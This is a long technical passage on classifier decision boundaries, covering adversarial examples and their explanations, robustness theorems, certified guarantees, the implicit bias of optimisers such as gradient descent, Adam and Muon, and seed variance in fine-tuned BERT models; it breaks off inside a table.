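The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that flips its label. For every network and every image they tried, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found a hardly visible change that flipped the label. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called the altered images adversarial examples. The result was surprising because a slightly altered photograph of a car still shows a car, so one would expect an accurate image classifier to keep this distance large.

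In one set of photographs, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. The average change, measured over 64 images, was about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes had much less effect. A small network for handwritten digits misclassified every training image after changes of about 0.058 per pixel chosen to cause errors, but none after random noise of about 0.1. The boundary was close to each digit only in particular directions, which random noise is very unlikely to hit. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, but later explanations do not require such pockets.

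### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a flat boundary can pass this close to the data when the inputs have many dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value and each weight of a linear discriminant is +1 or −1, and the weights are unrelated to the values. The score is then a sum of 150,528 terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is √150,528, or about 388.

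Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction moves the score towards zero changes the score by about 1,505, because the small contributions all add up. This is nearly four times the typical score, so the label flips. Shifts of about 0.0026 per value would be enough. If the direction of each shift is random, the shifts of 0.01 mostly cancel and move the score by only about 4.

With n values, the typical score grows like √n and the largest possible shift grows like n, so the change needed per value shrinks like 1/√n. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a real linear classifier, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When every pixel could change by 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

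Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of a real image also grows with n. If the weights suit the task, more than half of the values agree in sign with their weights. When 55% agree, the score is 0.55n − 0.45n = 0.1n, and flipping the label takes a change of 0.1 per value, however many values there are. They tested this by enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. At both sizes, an SVM had an error rate of 2.7%, and making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

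Besides high dimension, the linear argument needs a classifier whose score for a typical image is a sum of many contributions that nearly cancel. Tanay and Griffin constructed a case where this condition fails, using images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An image reaches the SVM's boundary only if the whole right half is turned grey, a change anyone can see.

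Neural networks also violate the argument's assumption that they are nearly linear around each input. A network of rectified linear units is linear only within each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial example crosses more of these regions than a path in a random direction. Many small contributions could still add up across regions if the score keeps falling in most of them.

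### Tilting the boundary towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that the training data do not fix the boundary. Suppose the first feature separates the classes and has a standard deviation of 1, while the second barely varies, with a standard deviation of 0.001. We can tilt the boundary by turning the weight vector away from the first feature and towards the second. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, turning the weight vector from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes the labels of a share

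(1/π) · [arctan(0.001 · tan θ₂) − arctan(0.001 · tan θ₁)]

of all inputs. Turning it from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the data were equally spread in all directions, the same turn would change 40% of them, by the θ/π formula for two separators.

Tilting the boundary moves it much closer to the data but changes hardly any labels. An input 1 unit from zero on the first feature and at zero on the second is cos θ from a boundary tilted by θ. This distance falls from 0.99 at 9 degrees to 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees, where the tilt has still changed less than 2% of the labels.

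If the second feature never varies in the data, like the covered pixel in the camera example, the tilt changes no labels. But a larger weight for that pixel lengthens w, so the distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ from each image to the boundary shrinks. Some of the boundaries that fit the camera's images equally well therefore pass as close as we like to every image.

A learning rule need not choose such a boundary. Tanay and Griffin trained soft-margin SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven values of C, the penalty for violating the margin. The angle between w and the line joining the two class means grew from about 4 degrees at the smallest C to about 83 degrees at the largest. The test error was lowest at an intermediate value. At larger values, the SVM fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and w tilted towards directions in which the digits varied little.

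The maximum-margin rule can even cause the tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-noise images with pure noise, the rule still separated all the training images, but only by using directions that happened to distinguish the noise images. This left its weight vector about 87 degrees from the line between the class means. The rule maximised the smallest distance to the boundary, but the average distance was tiny. A suitable soft margin, which let some noise images fall on the wrong side, kept the angle at about 3 degrees.

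The choice of units also affects how close the boundary passes to the inputs. In another test on the digits, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, which greatly magnified the directions that originally had almost none. The resulting SVM had a test error of only 1.5%, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels flipped its labels.

These results are for linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that a curved version of the same tilting affects deep networks.

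### New inputs outside the convex hull

In high dimensions, new inputs almost never fall between the training examples, at least in the sense of lying inside their convex hull. This makes the boundary's path through regions without training data matter more. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a 1988 result by Bárány and Füredi. As the paper states it, if fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point drawn the same way lies inside their hull approaches zero as d grows. In 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

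This is closely related to the stochastic separation theorems of Gorban and colleagues, because a point is outside the convex hull of the training set exactly when some hyperplane separates it from all the training points.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They randomly selected some of the 512 features that a trained network computes for ImageNet photographs. With 10 features, about 90% of test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and to 1% with 30. Data that follow a single winding curve can show the same effect, because the effect depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

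Classifiers can predict well outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues point out that image classifiers that match or beat people do so almost entirely on images outside it. An input outside the hull can also be unambiguous. In the perceptron example, the hull of the training points (3, 1) and (−1, −3) is the line segment between them. The input (6, 2) is outside this segment, but every separator through the origin labels it +. The ambiguous input (1, −1) is inside the hull, at the segment's midpoint.

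How far an input lies outside the hull may matter more than whether it lies outside. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts this distance at about 27% of the hull's diameter. It argues that the boundaries therefore have limited room to vary between the hull and the test images. Even so, a tiny shift in a boundary is enough to produce an adversarial example.

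### When closeness is unavoidable

Some theorems show that under certain assumptions every classifier must have a boundary close to most inputs. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, illustrate this with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The true class depends on whether the first coordinate, x₁, is positive. The squares of the n coordinates sum to 1, so the average of x₁² is 1/n. With n = 150,528, x₁ is typically about 0.0026 from zero, and at least 99.7% of the points have x₁ between −0.051 and 0.051. Nearly all points are therefore close to x₁ = 0, where the class changes.

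However, a change that crosses the equator also changes the true class, so this example doesn't show that small changes must cause a classifier to make errors. A 2018 result by Justin Gilmer and co-authors is about errors directly. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of such a sphere. Of all regions with this area, a round cap has the fewest points near it, and even around a cap, about 99% of the sphere lies within 4.7/√n of the region, which is about 0.012 for n = 150,528. The error rate must therefore be extremely low to keep errors far from ordinary inputs.

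The theorems in the survey differ in what they assume.

| Data | Classifiers covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two concentric spheres | Any | With a small fixed share of errors, changes of about 1/√n reach an error on average |
| Classes that are not too concentrated | Any | Small changes can flip most inputs |
| A smooth function of normally distributed numbers | Any | Sensitivity grows with dimension |
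| One specially constructed distribution | Any | High accuracy in high dimension brings vulnerability |
| Another constructed distribution, with well-separated classes | Networks of a fixed size | Every accurate network is vulnerable, but some larger network is accurate and stable |

The results for any classifier depend heavily on how the data are spread. Natural images are far from evenly spread, and Tanay and Griffin's explanation relies on directions in which the images barely vary. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation, but think the theory gives a plausible high-level explanation of the observed weaknesses.

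According to another theorem in the survey, for any given network architecture, some data distribution allows both robust and vulnerable networks with perfect accuracy. The weights of a robust network and a vulnerable one can be arbitrarily close. No accuracy test on ordinary inputs can tell these networks apart.

### Changes that transfer between networks

If each network's boundary had its own arbitrary tilt, a change that fooled one network should rarely fool another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of 60,000 digits. Changes just large enough to fool the first network on every test digit fooled the second on 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the second network misclassified 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for noise.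 The two boundaries were apparently in different places but close to the digits in similar directions.

Networks trained from different random seeds share the weakness too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained 12 such networks on the same digits and combined them into an ensemble. When they altered the test digits to fool just one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace the shared directions to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small permitted change to the input can reverse that correlation. A faint texture that people don't notice could be both. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for using such features, because they help predict the label.

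To test this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the data set looks almost entirely mislabelled. A new network trained on it classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, the old class determined the new one, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong label. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. The small changes must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary images.

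Fisher's rule, w = S⁻¹m, shows how such a feature can bring an accurate boundary close to the data. Suppose one feature averages +1 in the + class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fainter but more reliable feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two vary independently within each class, the weights are proportional to (4, 250). A typical + input, (1, 0.1), scores 4 + 25 = 29, and lowering the faint feature by 0.12 flips its label. A classifier that used only the first feature would keep this input's label under any change smaller than 1, but it would be wrong on about 2.3% of inputs. If the data are normally distributed and the classes are equally common, Fisher's boundary is the most accurate one possible, so its closeness to the data follows from maximizing accuracy.

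Ilyas and colleagues note that in other cases the choice among equally accurate boundaries does matter. They describe a distribution with many perfectly accurate classifiers, including a robust one, where training with standard losses produces a non-robust one.

Their explanation does not cover every adversarial example. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that do not transfer to other networks, and that a new network cannot learn to classify well from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, and proposes judging them by whether they also help under other learning paradigms.

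A more recent explanation is that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one feature can change the readings of others. For example, with three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, raising one by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. Small changes to many features can therefore add up to a large change in one reading.

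Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used this geometry to calculate which input changes should do the most damage in small artificial networks. An ordinary search found changes that closely matched their predictions. The share of changes that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged. They found signs of the same structure in image classifiers, but concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) similarly concludes, from experiments on toy models and an 18-layer image network, that superposition is at least one cause.

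### Robust training and certified guarantees

Developers can make distance from the boundary part of the training objective. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the loss after the worst permitted change to that example. For a linear discriminant and changes of up to ε per feature, the worst change lowers y·f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The maximum-margin rule uses the same sum when distance means the largest change in any one feature. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

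Such a test measures only how often one kind of search finds an error, and a better search may find more. A certified guarantee is a proof that no change up to a stated size can flip a given label. Szegedy and colleagues described one basis for such proofs, which is to calculate an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these bounds, L, is an upper bound for the whole network. If the highest score exceeds every other score by at least g, no change with a Euclidean length below g/(√2 · L) can flip the label.

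For a deep network, this guarantee may be correct but too weak to be useful. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to about 790,000. If the top score leads the second by 10, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of about 0.00001. An average change of 0.0065 across 150,528 values has a length of about 2.5. We can't use the bound to determine whether a change between these two lengths could also flip the label.

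Training can keep the bounds small. In the Parseval networks that Bastounis and colleagues describe, no layer stretches distances, so L is at most 1 and a lead of 10 guarantees a distance of about 7 from the boundary. They warn that such a constraint must reduce accuracy in some cases, because a network has to stretch the distance between two very close inputs to separate them.

Bastounis and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, in which an expert committee saw no clear winner between attacks and defences. They say that attackers have done better than defenders in experiments, and cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's claim that defences published at leading conferences have been surprisingly easy to overcome. They argue that rules on AI reliability must take the inevitability results into account if they set no numerical limits.

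A useful guarantee therefore has to state a norm and a size. A proof that covers changes of up to 0.01 per pixel does not cover shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, which can change values near an edge by much more. The proof also does not show that the original label was correct.

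## Which boundary gradient training selects, 2016–2026

Training a neural network produces one boundary, although many others would fit the data equally well. The optimiser, which is nearly always gradient descent or a variant of it, may determine which one. The network's design may matter more, if most settings of its weights give similar boundaries. Mathematicians can prove which boundary each of several optimisers approaches for linear classifiers, but most of the evidence for deep networks comes from experiments.

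### Networks that fit random labels

A network that classifies new inputs well can also learn a boundary that fails on them, so limits on the boundaries it can produce don't explain its success. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With the true labels, the network fitted every training image and classified 85.8% of the test images correctly. When the training images were given random labels, it still fitted every one, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing.

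The other networks they tried on CIFAR-10 fitted between 99.3% and 100% of the random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, with settings the team had chosen for the true labels. The common summary that networks fit random labels perfectly is slightly too strong for ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with d features. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line at distinct positions. Each example then gets one unit, which is zero up to a point just before that example and rises from there. Later units do not affect earlier examples, so we can move along the line and set each unit's final weight to give its example the right score. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the team cropped to 2,352 pixel values each, about 102,000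 weights are enough.

Error bounds that cover every separator are useless for a model class that can fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks could only produce simple boundaries, random labels would have caused many training errors. Instead, the training error stayed near zero and the test error rose.

Explicit restrictions on the weights do not fully explain the difference either. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or artificially varied training images, the small Inception network's accuracy on the true task fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%. These measures mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.8% without them, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

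Separators that fail on new inputs are easy to construct. For example, we could train a network on the correct training labels and wrong labels for the test images. If it fitted all these labels, it would classify the training data perfectly and get every test image wrong. Ordinary training does not produce that boundary, even though the same network can represent it.

### Why gradient descent approaches the maximum margin

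On separable data, logistic regression has no solution, and its weights keep growing during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction in which the weights grow. For a linear classifier with its boundary through the origin, and a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

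Here ŵ solves the maximum-margin problem with Euclidean distance. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. Because log t outgrows ρ(t), the direction of w approaches the direction of ŵ from any starting weights, even though the loss has no explicit margin term.

The proof starts from the fact that no finite w minimises the loss, so the gradient is never exactly zero. Gradient descent with a small step size still drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if every example's score goes to infinity on the correct side.

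As the scores grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate each gradient step. An example with score y(w·x) = s contributes about e^(−s) times yx to the step, so if the nearest example has a score of 10, it has about 22,000 times as much weight as one with a score of 20. Later changes to w are therefore almost entirely a sum of the nearest examples, each multiplied by its label and a positive number. Because w keeps growing, these changes eventually outweigh the starting weights and the early steps.

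The limiting direction is then a positive combination of only the nearest examples, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution. Those examples are its support vectors. The logarithm appears because each step adds about e^(−s) to the nearest score s, so s grows like log t.

The result depends on how quickly the loss falls off as the score grows. Soudry and colleagues report later work in which losses that fall off more slowly, as a power of the score, did not lead to the maximum margin. The result extends to several classes with softmax and cross-entropy loss, for almost all separable data sets.

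### A limit that training may never reach

The gap between the direction of w and its limit shrinks like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The training loss shrinks much faster, like 1/t, so it can be tiny while the boundary is still moving.

Suppose gradient descent runs on the earlier training points, (2, 1), labelled +, and (−2, −1), labelled −, starting at w = (−1, 2) with a step size of 0.1 on the summed logistic loss. Each step adds a multiple of (2, 1), which is perpendicular to the starting vector, so no step can remove the starting vector. After t steps, w is (−1, 2) + c(2, 1), where 5c is about log t. The new input (1, −1.5) scores 0.5c − 4, so its predicted label changes from − to + when c passes 8.

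That takes about e⁴⁰ steps, or 2 × 10¹⁷. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic the label would stay −, because the computer would start rounding the shrinking steps to zero before the label could change. If the starting weights were a tenth as large, the label would change in fewer than 60 steps. The starting weights can therefore decide the label in practice, even though the theorem shows that they are irrelevant in the limit.

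The covered pixel in the camera example behaves the same way. Its weight never changes from its starting value, but it slowly becomes a smaller part of w as the other weights grow. With the squared loss, its share would not keep shrinking, because w stops growing once the training scores match their targets. In the two-point example, gradient descent on the squared loss from the same start keeps labeling the new input − however long it runs.

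*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that the gap falls faster, like log t/√t, if the steps are scaled up as the gradient shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, the gap after a million steps is about 0.014, compared with 0.072 for 1/log t.

Gradient descent also differs slightly from the usual SVM in how it handles the constant b. It treats b like the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so it favours small values of both b and w, whereas the SVM ignores the size of b. Suppose there is one feature, with a + example at 5 and a − example at −1. The SVM puts the threshold halfway between them, at 2. Gradient descent approaches f(x) = 0.5x − 0.5, multiplied by a growing factor, so its threshold approaches 1, and the two rules label an input at 1.5 differently.

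Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between the 50th pass and the last, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the average loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, an image on the wrong side of the boundary gets a larger loss even if the boundary has not moved. A developer who stops when the held-out loss starts to rise may therefore stop too early. In this run, however, most of the improvement came before the training error reached zero. The held-out error rate was already 9.1% after 400 passes, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images.

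### Three optimisers on two points

Other optimisers turn the same gradient into different steps. Sign descent uses only the sign of each part of the gradient, so it changes every weight by the same amount. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient. When gradient descent and these two methods start from zero on the two training points, they go in different directions.

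| Optimiser | Every step adds a multiple of | Margin it maximises | Label of (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | Euclidean | + |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | Max-norm | − |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | ℓ1 | + |

Each margin is named after the norm used to measure the size of w. The max-norm is the largest absolute weight, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute weights. An engineer might choose between these margins by considering how sensors fail, but a developer who picks an optimiser because it trains faster also chooses a margin, without considering sensor failure.

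### Adam's slow change of direction

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the sum of ε and the square root of the second. The stability constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸ in the software library PyTorch. While the gradients are much larger than ε, their size nearly cancels out of the division and Adam behaves like sign descent. Once they are much smaller, ε dominates the denominator and Adam's steps are nearly proportional to the gradient.

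Earlier proofs showed that Adam approaches the maximum max-norm margin if ε is zero and the maximum Euclidean margin if ε is positive. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) calculated how long a run with a small positive ε spends between these two margins. They assumed that Adam uses all the training data at every step and that the step size shrinks over time.

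If the step size falls like 1/√t, Adam starts to follow the gradient after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε). At that point the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed Euclidean margin that no max-norm solution has grows like a power of 1/ε. This takes longer because the weight vector w is already long when Adam starts to follow the gradient, and the short steps after that turn it only slowly.

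A simplified Adam, without running averages and with a fixed step size of 0.001, shows how long this delay can be on the two training points. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the gradient shrinks to about the size of ε after 3,000 steps. The weights are then close to the direction (1, 1), which gives the new input (1, −1.5) the label −. The label changes to +, as under gradient descent, only after about 1.5 billion steps. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the gradient shrinks to about the size of ε after about 6,000 steps, and the label would change after about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps, but rounding would again stop the weights from changing before then.

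Fan and Szepesvári also trained a small two-layer network to distinguish handwritten 3s from 6s, using 100 training images and eight random seeds. The network typically classified all the training images correctly within ten steps. With ε = 10⁻⁸, its updates began to follow the gradient after about 3,000 steps. After 100,000 steps at this ε, none of the eight runs had reliably moved its margin halfway from the value that sign descent reached to the value that gradient descent reached. With ε = 10⁻⁴, three of the eight runs had.

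They point out that this late change can improve or worsen predictions on new inputs, depending on the data. They connect it to grokking, in which a network starts to predict well long after it has fitted its training data, and to the reverse, in which its predictions get worse long after that point. In the two-point example, the change helps if the true label of the new input is + and harms if it is −. The training error is zero throughout, so we cannot tell from it which is happening.

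### Batches and Muon

Training usually computes each step from a small batch of examples, because using all the data would be too slow. Batching does not change the limit of plain gradient descent for a linear classifier on separable data, but Baek, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that it can change the limit in the same setting for a version of Adam with ε = 0.

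When Adam uses all the data at each step, it divides each coordinate of the total gradient by roughly that coordinate's own size. When it uses one example at a time, it divides by the square root of an average of the squared per-example gradients, which may differ from the size of the total gradient. Baek and colleagues constructed data in which every feature of an example has the same absolute value. On such data the divisor is almost the same for every weight, so it has almost no effect on the direction of the step, and Adam approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin boundary.

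One of their data sets has four examples, all labelled +: (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). Adam with one example at a time approaches the Euclidean solution, whose weights are in the proportions 19, 13, 11 and 5, so it labels a new input at (5, −6, 0, 0) as +. Adam with all four examples at once approaches a max-norm solution. The first two weights are equal in every such solution, so the same input is labelled −. A developer who chooses the batch size to suit the memory of a graphics card may therefore change this label.

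On other data, Adam trained on one example at a time can approach the max-norm margin, or a margin in another norm that depends on the data. Baek and colleagues contrast it with Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients. Signum still approaches the max-norm margin at any batch size if its average gives enough weight to past gradients.

Muon, a newer optimiser that has attracted attention for training language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, which keeps the matrix's directions but gives them equal strength. On linear classifiers, this leads to the maximum margin in the spectral norm, which measures a matrix by its largest singular value. Calculating this update exactly takes a lot of computing, so the usual version approximates it with five rounds of a polynomial formula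 and adds a small constant for numerical stability.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these shortcuts change the limit for linear classifiers. When the gradient is much smaller than the stability constant, the polynomial's inputs are tiny, and its output is nearly proportional to them. Muon's steps then follow the gradient, and the weights approach the maximum margin in the Frobenius norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of all the matrix entries. As with Adam, this result describes the limit of long training, and an actual run may stop earlier.

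Their simplest example has one training input, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The Frobenius solution has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal diagonal weights. These are the weights (2, 1) and (1, 1) again, so the two solutions give different labels to a new matrix with 1 and −1.5 on its diagonal.

Removing the stability constant does not necessarily restore the spectral solution. Wu and colleagues show that a fixed number of rounds can produce a boundary that maximises neither margin. With a simpler cubic polynomial on their example, one round gives weights in a ratio of about 1.57 and labels the new matrix +, while two rounds give a ratio of about 1.22 and label it −. They also prove that the cubic version reaches the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows slowly during training.

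### From linear classifiers to networks

The proofs of the exact results for Adam's two phases, batching and practical Muon cover only linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues could apply their theorem to a deep network only in special cases, such as when training adjusts a single layer and, from some step on, no rectified linear unit switches between on and off for any training example.

A broader result covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c. A network of rectified linear units without added constants is one example. According to Gronich and Vardi's *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2019 that any direction in which the weights of such a network settle under gradient descent meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of a maximum-margin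 problem. The best solution normally meets these conditions, but worse ones can too, much as the ground is level on a minor hilltop as well as at the summit.

The two training points show the difference if we write the weights of a linear classifier as squares, w = (u₁², u₂²), and train u₁ and u₂ by gradient descent. This model is homogeneous, because doubling u multiplies every score by four. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest u for which both training points score at least 1 on the correct side. This solution has u₁² = 1/2 and u₂ = 0, so w points in the direction (1, 0). The longer vector u = (0, 1) also meets the KKT conditions, and it gives w the direction (0, 1). Gradient descent approaches the first solution if u₁ starts nonzero and the second if u₁ starts at 0. The two resulting boundaries label the point (1, −1.5) differently.

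Neither boundary has the direction (2, 1), which gradient descent reaches when it adjusts w directly. The margin in Lyu and Li's theorem depends on the norm of the network's weights, and weights with a small norm need not give a boundary far from the inputs. Soudry and colleagues note that nobody yet knows in general how to translate a preference among weights into a preference among boundaries.

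Gronich and Vardi extend the KKT result to Muon with the exact calculation and to Adam with ε = 0. They assume that step sizes shrink over time, that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin, and that the network is smooth, which excludes ordinary rectified linear units. In their experiments, too, the margin that training maximised depended on the optimiser.

### Would random weights do as well?

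Another explanation gives the optimiser a much smaller role. Suppose we drew a network's weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. If most of those draws gave simple boundaries, almost any method of fitting the data would probably find a simple one. Even in a linear classifier, some labellings take up more of the weight space than others, as the different-sized cones in the perceptron example show.

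Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found in 2018 that the differences are far larger in neural networks. Their small networks took seven binary inputs, which gives 128 possible input patterns and 2¹²⁸ ways to label them. When they drew the weights at random, simple labellings came up vastly more often than complicated ones. This is compatible with the random-label experiments. No simple boundary fits random labels, so training on them must end at one of the rare complicated boundaries. Gradient descent can find these even though drawing weights at random almost never would.

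Some tests support the explanation. In 2021, Chris Mingard and co-authors estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce a given set of test predictions. This frequency correlated strongly with how often gradient training produced the same predictions. In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors trained small networks without gradients. One of their methods drew random weights until a draw fit all the training examples. On small two-class image tasks, these networks classified new images about as well as gradient-trained ones. The method works only with very few training examples, because the chance that a random draw fits them all shrinks quickly as their number grows.

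Other tests show that the optimiser and the starting weights still matter. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein reported in 2024 that, with few training examples, wider networks predicted better under gradient training but not when their weights were drawn at random. Deeper networks predicted worse under both methods, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. Shengchao Liu and co-authors trained networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones. Without explicit restrictions on the weights, these networks fitted the correct labels but did much worse on new images than networks with ordinary starting weights. Gradient descent from a bad start can therefore reach a boundary that predicts poorly on new data, even if such boundaries take up very little of the weight space.

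The two-point example shows why the volume of weight space may explain good average accuracy without determining individual labels. Of all the separators of those points, 54% label (1, −1.5) as + and 46% label it −. Random draws would therefore split almost evenly, while gradient descent from zero always gives + and sign descent always gives −.

### A strong preference for simple features

In 2020, Harshay Shah and co-authors tested how strongly networks prefer simple boundaries, a tendency called simplicity bias. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to learn the task, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the photographs.

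The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digits. Replacing the digits in test images with randomly chosen ones reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, while doing the same with the photographs hardly changed it. The training data were consistent with a boundary based on digits, one based on photographs, and many that combined them, but the networks repeatedly learned one based on digits.

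In other experiments, the networks still relied on the simplest feature when a more complex one predicted the labels better. Training an ensemble did not reliably fix this, because its members tended to use the same simple feature. A strong bias toward simple features makes the outcome more repeatable but not necessarily right, and it can cause errors when a simple feature stops predicting the class.

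The square-weights example shows how gradient descent can produce such a preference. Each step changes u₁ and u₂ in proportion to their current values, but the rate is twice as high for u₁ because the first feature is twice as large in the training data. The first weight grows faster, and faster still as it gets larger, until the second feature has almost no influence. This is only an analogy for the deep networks in Shah's experiments, where "simple" refers to the shape of the boundary a feature needs, not the feature's size.

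### How far boundaries repeat

In 2022, Gowthami Somepalli and co-authors compared whole regions of trained networks' decision boundaries. They took three images at a time and used the plane through them, where each point is a weighted mixture of the three. They then measured how much of the plane two networks classified the same way.

Pictures of the decision boundaries were very similar for networks with the same architecture but different seeds, especially wide networks. Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries. The similarity across seeds agrees with the results for Lockfisch and colleagues' medical image classifiers, in which two runs of one architecture usually disagreed on only a small share of test images.

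Very narrow networks, like wide ones, gave similar boundaries from one seed to the next. At intermediate widths, near the point where a network could only just fit all its training labels, the boundaries broke up into many small regions that differed between runs. One plausible reason is that a network of this size has to bend its boundary around each mislabelled example but has little freedom to do so smoothly, so small differences in training lead to different shapes.

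These comparisons use planes through images similar to the training data. Two networks can agree on nearly all of such a plane and still differ along a direction in which the training images never vary, such as the brightness of the covered pixel.

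## Equal test scores and unequal behaviour on changed inputs, 2019–2026

Two classifiers can get the same score on ordinary test data and behave very differently once the inputs change. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned each copy, meaning they trained it further for one task, on the same examples. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a new last layer and in the order of the examples.

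### One hundred versions of BERT

The task was natural language inference, in which the model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On held-out examples from the same data set, MNLI, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of versions gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the versions on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The table gives the accuracy on five types of pair for which "entailment" is wrong. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

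| Type of pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
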